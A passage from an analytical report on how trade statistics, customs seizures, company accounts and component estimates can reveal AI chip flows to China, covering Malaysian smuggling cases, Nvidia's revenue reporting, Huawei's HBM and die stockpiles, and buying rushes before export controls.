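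Officials already suspected onward shipment. In March 2025, the month before the record, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Exports of computer systems from Taiwan had also jumped in December 2023, shortly after Washington tightened its controls on China. Diversion could explain that jump, but so could data centres built abroad for Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips at home.

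The mirror gap gives some idea of scale. Malaysia's GPU imports from the start of 2024 to April 2025 totaled about $11.3 billion, while the unmatched server trade with China was $3.2 billion across all of 2024 and 2025. Even if all of that trade came out of those imports, more than 70% of their value would be left for other uses. Both readings are therefore probably partly true, with local use the larger share, unless a lot of hardware reached China through third countries or without appearing in the Chinese records.

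The surge by itself barely helps distinguish rapid data-centre construction from large-scale smuggling. Either would make such a jump likely, so the likelihood ratio between them is near 1. Even if the chips are used in Malaysia, the user could be Chinese, since Chinese companies rent computing power there.

In November 2026 the Malaysian government was investigating alleged re-exports, and by December it had asked Washington which companies were importing Nvidia chips. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers. Customs declarations normally name the importer, but if AI servers and office servers share a code, officials can't easily tell which importers to look at.

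### Single shipments and contracts

Monthly totals don't identify the companies involved. For some countries, trade data are available for individual shipments, often with a description of the goods, and investigators can search them for the names of restricted chips. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, on their way to two Chinese companies. One trail led from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Etron Vietnam, and on to Suzhou Etron in China.

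C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, did the same on a larger scale in a study published that September. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or roughly 450 to 540 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled through 2025.

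C4ADS also read Chinese procurement documents from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, which cover the buyer's end of the trade. Its report *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counts at least 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutions for about $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, awarded a contract that included four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, to help control a container terminal remotely. It had not yet awarded the contract, so the tender is evidence of demand but not of delivery.

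The buyers often included the chips in large orders for many kinds of equipment, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. A search of contract titles would miss most of these purchases, and a search by value might miss them too, because the chips are a small part of the price.

C4ADS says that its totals almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents name. This is surely right, but the size of the undercount is unknown, because we don't know what share of smugglers name chips such as the H100 on shipping documents. That share is presumably small. The study is better evidence of how chips travel and who handles them than of how many there are. It also has little bearing on a concentrated training effort, because all 56 chips would make up less than 3% of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, and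 they went to institutions in at least six cities.

### False declarations

Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport show why searching for the right code or chip name can fail. On 5 June 2026 customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the airport's free trade zone. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), their shipping papers listed them as "computer components". On 15 October officers found another 30 servers there, declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the June one.

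A complete server belongs under 8471. A clerk relying on the June papers would probably have entered the goods under 8473.30, as computer parts. The October description would put the goods somewhere in chapter 85 (electrical goods), where a search of computer imports and exports would miss them.

Officials valued the June servers at 52.9 million ringgit and the October ones at about 50 million. At the October exchange rate, that is about $180,000 for each June server and $407,000 for each October server. No ordinary component costs that much, so a false description would stand out if the declared value were accurate, but a smuggler can also falsify the value.

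Both consignments had arrived by air from abroad and were due to leave for another Asian country, with Malaysia listed only as a transit point. Countries usually exclude goods in transit from their trade statistics. If the servers had not been seized, Malaysia might have recorded no trade, or some exports of components, while the country of arrival could have recorded servers. Repeated shipments like these could produce a gap like the one between the Malaysian and Chinese figures. But the two seizures together are worth about $25 million, less than 1% of that gap, and officials did not disclose the final destination.

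### Late figures and hidden chips

Taiwan publishes its export totals quickly. EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026) reported the October total on 9 November. International databases take much longer because they must collect and reconcile reports from many countries. Arriagada (2026), in *Tracking who trades with whom around the world*, added the International Monetary Fund's 2025 figures to a set of charts in late October 2026. The latest data in OEC's March 2026 report were from 2023. A developer could install a cluster, finish a 100-day training run and release the model before such a database covered the month the chips arrived.

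Mirror statistics, which compare two countries' records of the same trade, work only with the figures each country originally reported, and some databases replace or merge those figures. When a country's own reports are insufficient, the IMF fills in the figures from that country's trading partners. A mirror comparison would then compare a partner's figures with themselves and find perfect agreement. The BACI database, which OEC uses, merges the exporter's and importer's reports into a single figure, which removes the gap an analyst would be looking for.

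Chips also cross borders inside other goods, which can distort the figures. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips, given how many it uses and how few it makes. Yet the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of the world total. Most of the rest presumably arrived inside phones, cars, computers and servers, which have their own customs codes.

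A country could therefore import 100,000 AI chips without adding anything to its imports under code 8542, if they all came installed in servers. Adding server imports and exports to the total includes these chips but can count others twice. For example, a chip that enters Malaysia as an integrated circuit and leaves in a server appears once under each code. Hong Kong's separate customs cause a similar error, since a chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen counts as two exports.

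## What do suppliers' and buyers' accounts show?

Listed companies have to publish their accounts, so the accounts of AI chip sellers and buyers provide a second set of records. Their clear advantage over customs data is that Nvidia books the revenue from a chip whether it ships on its own or inside a server. But accounts show which company paid for a chip, and the chip may be in a different country from that company.

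### Nvidia's sales by country

Nvidia's quarterly reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, include a table of revenue by country. But a single sale can involve several countries. For example, a Chinese internet company might order servers from Nvidia for a data centre in Malaysia and have the bill sent to its Singapore office. If it buys the servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer instead, Nvidia's direct customer is Taiwanese, and the table may not reflect the Chinese company's involvement at all.

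Until the middle of 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by customers' billing address, which made Singapore look like a very large market. Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, lists $23.7 billion in revenue from Singapore for the year to January 2025, or 18% of Nvidia's total, compared with $17.1 billion from China. But shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue. This gap encouraged suspicion that chips were passing through Singapore to China.

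Nvidia said in a footnote to its report for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025 that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that over 99% of the "controlled" data-centre computing revenue billed there came from orders by US-based customers. This suggests that customers based outside the US ordered few of the most powerful chips billed through Singapore. However, the footnote's list of controlled products does not include the H20, and the figure doesn't rule out a US-based customer reselling the chips.

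Nvidia changed the basis in its next report but one, for the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia now assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and it restated earlier figures to match. Singapore no longer has its own line. Subtracting one restated period from another gives the April 2025 quarter on both bases:

| Country | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
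|---|---|---|
| United States | $20.7 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Singapore | $9.0 billion | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | $7.2 billion | $7.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $5.5 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Other | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |

China's figure is 75% higher on the new basis, although the sales are the same, so an analyst who joined the old series to the new one would see a false jump in Chinese buying. Nvidia had presumably sent many of the Chinese companies' bills to Singapore. This doesn't contradict the 99% figure, since the purchases could have been H20s, gaming chips or other products not on the controlled list.

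Revenue on the new basis, by customer headquarters, can't serve as a measure of AI chips entering China. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia recorded $7.9 billion from customers with headquarters in China. But its shipments of Hopper data-centre products to China were less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, so at least $7 billion came from something other than those shipments. Chips for games, PCs and workstations are unlikely to explain all of it, because the division that sells them took in only $7.2 billion worldwide. Some of the remainder was probably networking equipment, or hardware for Chinese server makers to sell abroad, but Nvidia doesn't give the split.

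Taiwan's figure is even harder to interpret, because Taiwanese manufacturers build servers for other companies. The figure rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion between the April and July quarters of 2026, while the American figure fell slightly. Nvidia estimated that 86% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the October 2025 quarter was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 14% could have been as much as $1.9 billion, enough to buy about 50,000 Blackwell chips, and Nvidia did not say where those end customers were.

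Nvidia has strong reasons to report its total revenue accurately, because shareholders can sue if it misleads them. It has more to gain from how it describes its buyers, since a large unexplained figure for Singapore, for example, invites questions about smuggling. Shareholders are already suing over who was buying in an earlier period. In a case that began in 2018, they allege that Nvidia misled them about how much of the demand for its chips came from cryptocurrency miners. A court certified the case as a class action in March 2026.

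### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia seldom discloses how many chips it sells. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue:

1. Take Nvidia's data-centre revenue for a quarter and subtract networking equipment. The rest is "compute" revenue, of which Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% is hardware.
2. Divide this among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia's executives told investors about each model's sales.
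3. Divide each model's revenue by its price, for which Epoch AI sets a range from press reports and analysts' estimates.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with random values from the ranges, to get a median and a 90% interval.

Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025. At Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that revenue represents between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

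Prices are the hardest input to check. Nvidia negotiates them with each customer, and some of its revenue comes from whole servers rather than chips alone. Excluding networking revenue has also become harder, because the tables in Nvidia's July 2026 report divide data-centre revenue by type of customer and no longer list networking separately.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales through October 2025 of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China, which gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. (Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The Blackwell count, about 15% too low, is the better guide to the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI revised its Hopper assumptions after comparing the count with Nvidia's figure. When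 Epoch AI corrected an error in its code in January 2026, the Hopper count rose above that figure, and Epoch AI raised its price assumptions in response.

This method can assign chips to a country only if Nvidia makes a model specifically for that country, such as the H20 for China. Nvidia sells the H200 worldwide, so an analyst has to rely on the company for China's share of the revenue. The method can't identify the buyer in either case.

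Huawei doesn't publish the revenue figures that the method needs, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the Ascend 910C and 152,000 of the older 910B, while Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000 Ascends. You and colleagues suggest that this may cover only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had also obtained processors from TSMC and memory from abroad. The department also has a reason to favor a low figure, because it has to defend its export controls.

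Epoch AI relied mostly on SemiAnalysis, whose work was more detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000 and the Commerce Department's far fewer.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing its sales totals among the large buyers, using their financial reports, their capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of big data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, or about 1 million, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as their main source of computing power.

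The 5% figure for China's share is much lower than the 10% that Epoch AI later derived from customs records, partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, would raise the share to between 8% and 9%. Different dates and methods may account for the rest of the gap.

The larger problem for anyone looking for a concentrated training effort is that China is a single entry. The data break down the American total by company, but an analyst can't tell whether a million H100e in China belong to three companies or three hundred. Even a breakdown by company would leave out the chips each company rents, and most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026).

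### Counting the components

Epoch AI also estimates how much of the world's chip-making capacity each designer uses. It tracks three components: wafers that TSMC processes with its most advanced methods, advanced packaging, and HBM. It works back from the number of chips of each model to the components they needed. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* dates this use to the quarter when the factories consumed the components, before the finished chips were sold.

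The results can show which component is limiting production and whether the sales estimates are plausible. If the estimated sales required more HBM than the world's factories had made, the chip count would have to be wrong. But the results don't identify the buyer, because an H200 still at the wafer stage could go to Texas or Shanghai.

The data cover only Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so they leave out Huawei's production. A similar count for Huawei would need records of what its suppliers sold it, such as Samsung's HBM sales to China before the December 2024 controls. The data also give little warning, despite the early dating, because in late November 2026 they still ended with the last quarter of 2025.

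### What Chinese buyers disclose

Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest cloud companies, publish quarterly results. The most useful figure in them is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. One year's share is about twice the roughly $8 billion that the H100s for a 10²⁷-operation run would cost, but the money must also pay for buildings, power and ordinary servers. Alibaba also has a reason to announce a large sum, because doing so pleases investors and officials, and it can revise the plan later.

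Actual spending is better evidence than planned spending, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to a company's ambitions. Tencent reported capital expenditure of 13 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) for the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier. Its executives attributed the drop to the supply of AI chips. That may well be true, but Tencent also has a reason to say so, because it avoids looking less committed to AI than its rivals.

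An $8 billion purchase would be impossible to miss against that quarterly figure. A cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $60 million at $30,000 a chip. That is around 3% of the quarter's spending, and outsiders would not notice it. Capital expenditure can also exclude chips that a company rents, because cloud rental fees usually count as operating costs.

Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported that its inventories grew from about 1.8 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to about 2.8 billion three months later. Its revenue rose by more than half in the following quarter. In this case rising inventory was an early sign of higher sales, but inventory can also pile up because customers have stopped buying. Advance payments from customers help to distinguish the two, since customers who have lost interest don't pay early. Neither inventories nor advance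 payments show who will eventually use the chips.

Several of the companies most likely to attempt a very large run publish much less. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is privately held, and its spending plans are known mostly from press reports that cite unnamed sources. Huawei publishes an annual report but does not say how many Ascend chips it sells. DeepSeek disclosed the cluster that trained V3 but not its total stock of chips. A low count makes DeepSeek's engineers look efficient and avoids questions about restricted hardware. Huawei could reassure customers with a high count, but that would also draw attention to where it obtained foreign components.

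These companies would probably be just as quiet if they were preparing an unusual run, so their silence is not evidence either way.

### Which entries come before delivery

Some accounting entries appear before a chip reaches its buyer, and only these could warn of a planned run before the hardware arrives.

| Entry | Whose accounts | Usual timing | Other explanations for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
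| Purchase commitment | Chip designer or buyer | Months or years before delivery | General growth, fear of shortages |
| Prepayment | Buyer, with a matching advance in the seller's accounts | Before delivery | A supplier with the power to demand cash early |
| Inventory | Chip designer or server maker | Before the sale | Weak demand |
| Revenue | Seller | Around delivery | Higher prices |
| Capital expenditure | Buyer | Around payment, often after delivery | Buildings, power, ordinary servers |
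| Depreciation | Buyer | Once the equipment is ready for use | Other new equipment |

Purchase commitments come earliest. Nvidia's rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives $390 billion for October. But Nvidia makes these commitments to its own suppliers to meet several years of worldwide demand, so a Chinese order for $8 billion of chips would be about 2% of the October total. Nvidia also doesn't always need what it has committed to buy. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, it took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase obligations that it no longer expected to need, after a much larger charge for the H20 a year earlier.

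Sales forecasts are poor evidence of chip purchases because they can leave out sales that may still happen. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's November 2026 forecast assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, although the US government had granted licences for some H200 sales there. Investors react badly when a company misses its forecast, so Nvidia has good reason to exclude sales that the US or Chinese government could block.

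The buyer's own commitments and prepayments would be more informative, because they belong to a known company. A prepayment is particularly good evidence of intent, since the buyer has already paid. But the accounts often combine payments for chips with those for construction, software or other goods, and may omit the supplier's name.

Publication takes time as well. Nvidia's latest quarter ran from 27 July to 25 October 2026, and the company published the results on 17 November. If a buyer on the same schedule had prepaid for chips on 1 August, the public would have learned of it 108 days later. The disclosure would still be useful if the chips took six months to arrive. If they took one month, the buyer could have installed them and finished much of a 100-day training run before anyone outside saw the entry.

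## Why do purchases jump before export controls take effect?

A company that expects to lose access to a chip can gain by buying early, even if it plans nothing beyond its ordinary business. This ties up money, and the chips lose value as faster ones appear. Buying early makes sense when the probability of a ban, multiplied by the loss from being short of chips, exceeds these costs.

Suppose a chip costs $25,000, and buying it six months early costs $5,000 in interest and lost value. If the company waits and a ban arrives first, it pays an extra $25,000 for the chip on the grey market. Buying early is therefore cheaper on average if the company thinks a ban is more than 20% likely, so a press report about a possible rule can be enough to start a rush. Sellers also have a reason to hurry, because they are about to lose the customer.

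### A spike without a change of plan

Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips a month. At the end of September it learns that a ban will take effect on 1 January, so it decides to buy its chips for the first half of next year before the ban starts.

| Period | Steady buying, per month | Buying ahead, per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–September | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| October–December | 10,000 | 30,000 |
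| January–June | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total over 18 months | 180,000 | 180,000 |

An analyst who projected the December rate forward would expect the company to buy 360,000 chips a year, three times what it needs. Even the total for the first calendar year is 50% above normal. The totals in the two columns match only over the full 18 months, so cumulative purchases are a better guide to the company's needs than monthly ones, if the period includes the months after the ban.

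Suppose a second company has the same ordinary needs but also wants 50,000 chips for a new training cluster. It buys 140,000 chips between October and December, instead of the first company's 90,000. But a more cautious company with no new cluster could also buy 140,000, by covering eleven months of future needs instead of six. After a complete ban neither can buy more chips, so later purchases won't show which one is building a cluster. But the company with the new cluster installs 50,000 chips at once, while the cautious one uses up its stock over eleven months.

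### Samsung's memory

Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in this way in 2024. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, August 2024) reported that the companies had been buying more since early that year. One source said China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, satellite manufacturers and a start-up called Haawking. They mostly wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the newest type.

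Chinese buyers had plenty of warning before the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) counts nine months of signals from Washington before the rule appeared on 2 December 2024. Sellers then had until 31 December to comply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM between those two dates, each stack being a finished unit made of several layers of memory. The largest part of the rush therefore came after the announcement, when buyers knew what the rule would cover.

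The purchases would have been hard to spot in customs totals. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes in a 2026 analysis of Huawei, 7 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would be worth about $1.7 billion, less than 0.2% of world exports of integrated circuits in 2024.

Published breakdowns of the whole stockpile differ. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues count 13 million stacks, of which 11.4 million came directly from Samsung and the rest through other suppliers and routes. Grunewald and Akula attribute all 13 million to Samsung, with 6 million before the announcement and 7 million after. The two accounts are consistent if the 6 million consists of 4.4 million that Samsung sold directly before December and 1.6 million that came by other routes. This agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are right, because Grunewald and Akula present the 7 million as a reported figure and probably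 took it from SemiAnalysis.

It is also unclear how much of the memory belonged to Huawei. An earlier SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), attributed all 13 million stacks to Huawei, while Epoch AI assumed Huawei had 80% of them.

An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if Huawei had them all and wasted none. Epoch AI assumed that only 80% of chips survive packaging. On that assumption, each working 910C uses up ten stacks on average, and each older 910B, which has half the memory, uses five. Epoch AI's estimate of the remaining stock then works out as follows:

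| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's assumed 80% share | 10.4 million |
| Used for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | −1.5 million |
| Used for about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remainder would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI inferred the remainder from estimates of Huawei's production, not from a count of its stock.

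If Huawei had used its whole share of the memory for 910Cs, it could have made about 1.04 million of them, equivalent to 790,000 H100s. That is more than twice what the 10²⁷-operation run would need. But Huawei used most of the memory over more than a year of production, and it sells its chips to other companies.

Some Samsung memory kept reaching China after the deadline. The rule covered loose stacks but not memory permanently attached to a chip. Patel, Nishball and Xie allege that a Samsung distributor, CoAsia Electronics, supplied HBM2E to the design company Faraday, which had it attached to cheap processors with solder weak enough for Chinese buyers to remove the memory. SemiAnalysis later inferred from the companies' revenues, which had returned to normal, that this trade had stopped. Epoch AI calls its own estimate of HBM smuggling highly speculative, but it thinks that smuggled memory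 in 2025 let Huawei keep enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs.

### Processor dies without memory

Huawei also had a large stock of dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic. It obtained them by evading US controls, which had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The scheme came to light in 2024, when the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*

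Government officials gave a figure of more than 2 million dies to the authors of CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million. A 910C contains two dies, but neither count can simply be halved to get a number of finished chips. A die without HBM can't get data fast enough to be of much use for AI, so the scarcer component sets the limit:

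finished 910Cs ≈ packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

With 2.9 million dies and 10.4 million stacks, Huawei would have enough dies for 1.45 million chips but memory for only 1.3 million. At an 80% packaging yield, it could finish about 1.04 million, and the leftover dies would be worth very little. With only 2 million dies, the dies would run out first and Huawei could finish about 800,000 chips. (CSIS's industry sources put the packaging yield at about 75%, which would reduce this to 750,000.)

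Huawei's supplies of memory and dies were close to the ratio that the chips require, four memory stacks for each die. This suggests that Huawei bought the memory for dies it already had or expected to get, as a manufacturer would. But the match could be a coincidence, because the amount of memory depended partly on how much Samsung could supply.

### Memory as the limit on Huawei's output

Huawei can replace the TSMC dies more easily than the foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already makes Ascend dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would lack the HBM to finish them all. They also noted that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM and the equipment for making it, but had not asked for more access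 to TSMC or to lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The request is good evidence that HBM was the main shortage, because governments ask for what they need most.

Forecasts of China's HBM production in 2026 differ widely. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula expected about 7 million stacks from all Chinese manufacturers, enough for about 600,000 chips, though they called their estimate highly uncertain.

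Huawei has found a partial way around the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s:

| Chips | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips use no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's request, where slow memory matters less. The total therefore probably overstates how much Huawei can add to China's training capacity. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out during 2026, after which output will depend on Chinese production and smuggling.

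### The chip orders of 2023

An earlier rush was for finished Nvidia chips. *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (Financial Times, August 2023) linked large orders to concern that the United States would soon tighten its controls. According to Malay Mail (2023), Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery in 2023, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

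Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* reports Nvidia's explanation that internet companies routinely spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. Fear of a ban can also contribute, since it gives a growing company one more reason to order early.

An A800 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 2023 deliveries would equal about 32,000 H100e. In a single cluster, they could perform a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. But four rival companies had ordered the chips, and nothing in the report indicated that they planned to pool them.

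The October 2023 rule stopped sales of both the A800 and the H800, so sellers could no longer lawfully deliver any of those chips due in 2024. The H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months before the rule, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. That was long enough for DeepSeek to buy the chips for V3 lawfully.

Nvidia's sales to China do not show a clear dip after the October rule. The company designed the H20 chip to comply with the rule and reportedly shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024. When a seller can replace a banned product with a legal one, an analyst who counts all its chips together may see no dip.

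### Chipmaking machines

Chinese companies also hurried to buy the machines that make chips, and here customs figures cover the whole period.

| Year | China's imports of chipmaking machines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over $41 billion | Quartz |
| 2022 | About $35 billion | Implied by the 2023 growth rate |
| 2023 | Almost $40 billion | Bloomberg Law |
| 2024 | $47.1 billion | TrendForce |
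| 2025 | $51.1 billion | Silverado |

The clearest rush was for lithography machines. The Netherlands, home of the leading manufacturer ASML, was due to restrict exports in January 2024. Quartz reported that China's imports of Dutch lithography machines in November 2023 were more than ten times those of a year earlier. December imports rose almost 1,000%, to $1.1 billion, according to Business Standard.

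Over the whole of 2023, China's purchases of all chipmaking machines rose by a much smaller 14%, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Buys Near-Record $40 Billion of Chip Gear to Beat US Curbs* (2024). Most of the increase came late in the year. Mobile World Live reports $18 billion for the first seven months, which leaves about $22 billion of the $40 billion total for the last five, so the monthly average rose from $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion.

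Measured growth also depends on the comparison period and the customs codes used. Imports in the first seven months of 2024 reached almost $26 billion, a record according to Taipei Times (2024). That was 44% more than in the same months of 2023, but only 20% more than in 2022. Hsiao, in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*, used a narrower customs category and found growth of 46% for 2023, more than three times Bloomberg's figure.

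China's imports of chipmaking equipment did not fall after the surge, as they should have if companies had only moved their purchases forward. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) gives $47.1 billion for 2024, and Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* reports 4% growth in 2025. (Silverado's growth rate implies about $49 billion for 2024, so the two probably counted slightly different goods.) The industry association SEMI, which measures spending on equipment rather than imports, found a fall of only 0.5% in 2025. Much of the surge must therefore have gone into new factories. Fear of further rules may also have kept companies buying ahead, with each rush starting before the last had ended.

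China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first half of 2024, according to Wccftech's *ASML, AMAT Among Firms That Sold Record $26 Billion Chip Equipment*. The share then fell. Tom's Hardware puts it at 36% for all of 2024 and 29.1% for 2025, still about twice the 2022 level.

A fall in imports from one country can also be mistaken for a fall in total purchases. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion and those from Singapore rose by 17% to $5.7 billion. The three largest American toolmakers booked close to $19 billion of sales to China in their 2025 fiscal years, so most of their machines must have come from factories outside the United States.

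The lithography machines that SMIC bought before the Dutch controls began had the same weakness as Huawei's dies. By December 2024, SMIC had enough lithography machines to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month, according to CSIS's industry sources, but its output of its most advanced chips was far lower because it lacked American machines for etching and inspection. Machine purchases also come long before a training run, because a factory has to install the machines, learn to use them and make the chips before anyone can build a cluster.

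### Telling a rush from a plan

Timing is the first thing to check, because purchases that rise within weeks of a leak and concentrate on the goods the rule will cover are probably a response to the rule. CSIS notes that Reuters reported the likely HBM controls in late July 2024 and that large-scale stockpiling was under way by early August. Some companies act on less than a leak, so an analyst who looks only for published rules can't explain all early purchases. CXMT began buying equipment for making HBM in February 2024, after American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target. It also stockpiled years' worth of tools in case Washington put it on a trade blacklist, which hadn't happened when SemiAnalysis reported this in September 2025.

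A rush also tends to involve many buyers, because a new rule would affect them all at once. Baidu, Tencent and a small start-up are unlikely to share a secret training project. But the number of buyers can overstate how widely the goods are spread. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's Chinese customers passed much of the memory they bought on to Huawei. Even then, the memory was concentrated at a chip manufacturer, which is different from concentrating finished chips in one training run.

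A later drop in purchases is good evidence that buyers moved purchases forward, if they were still free to buy. After a complete ban, it shows only that sellers obeyed the law. The drop also comes too late to serve as a warning. In the example at the start of this section, the analyst has to wait until the end of June to confirm that the company's total was normal.

These signs don't rule out a concentrated effort, because a government preparing one would also want to stockpile before a ban. It would probably buy at the same time as everyone else, and the general rush would help hide its purchases. If an analyst thinks a spike before an expected ban is 95% likely when a country is preparing a concentrated run and 90% likely when it is not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Seeing a spike would then raise a 10% probability of a concentrated run to about 10.5%. The 90% may be too low, since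 CSIS describes stockpiling as China's repeated first response to export controls. Huawei had already built up a multiyear stock of American chips before the 2020 rules.

The size of the stockpile relative to ordinary needs is more informative. Huawei's share of the HBM would last about a year and a half at its 2025 rate of production, and a careful manufacturer might well want that much when facing a ban of unknown length. A five-year supply would be much harder to explain as caution, because most of the memory would be obsolete before Huawei could use it.

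## What did China's H20 buying wave of early 2025 mean?

The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, almost as much as the $17 billion Nvidia had earned from all its sales in China over the previous year. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just within American export limits. Observers disagreed about why the companies were buying. Nvidia later had to disclose how much it had delivered, so the episode is a good test of what chip orders can show.

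### From DeepSeek-R1 to the licence rule

Two events in January 2025 could each have started a rush. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. In the same month, Reuters reported that US officials were considering curbs on the H20. The rest followed within three months:

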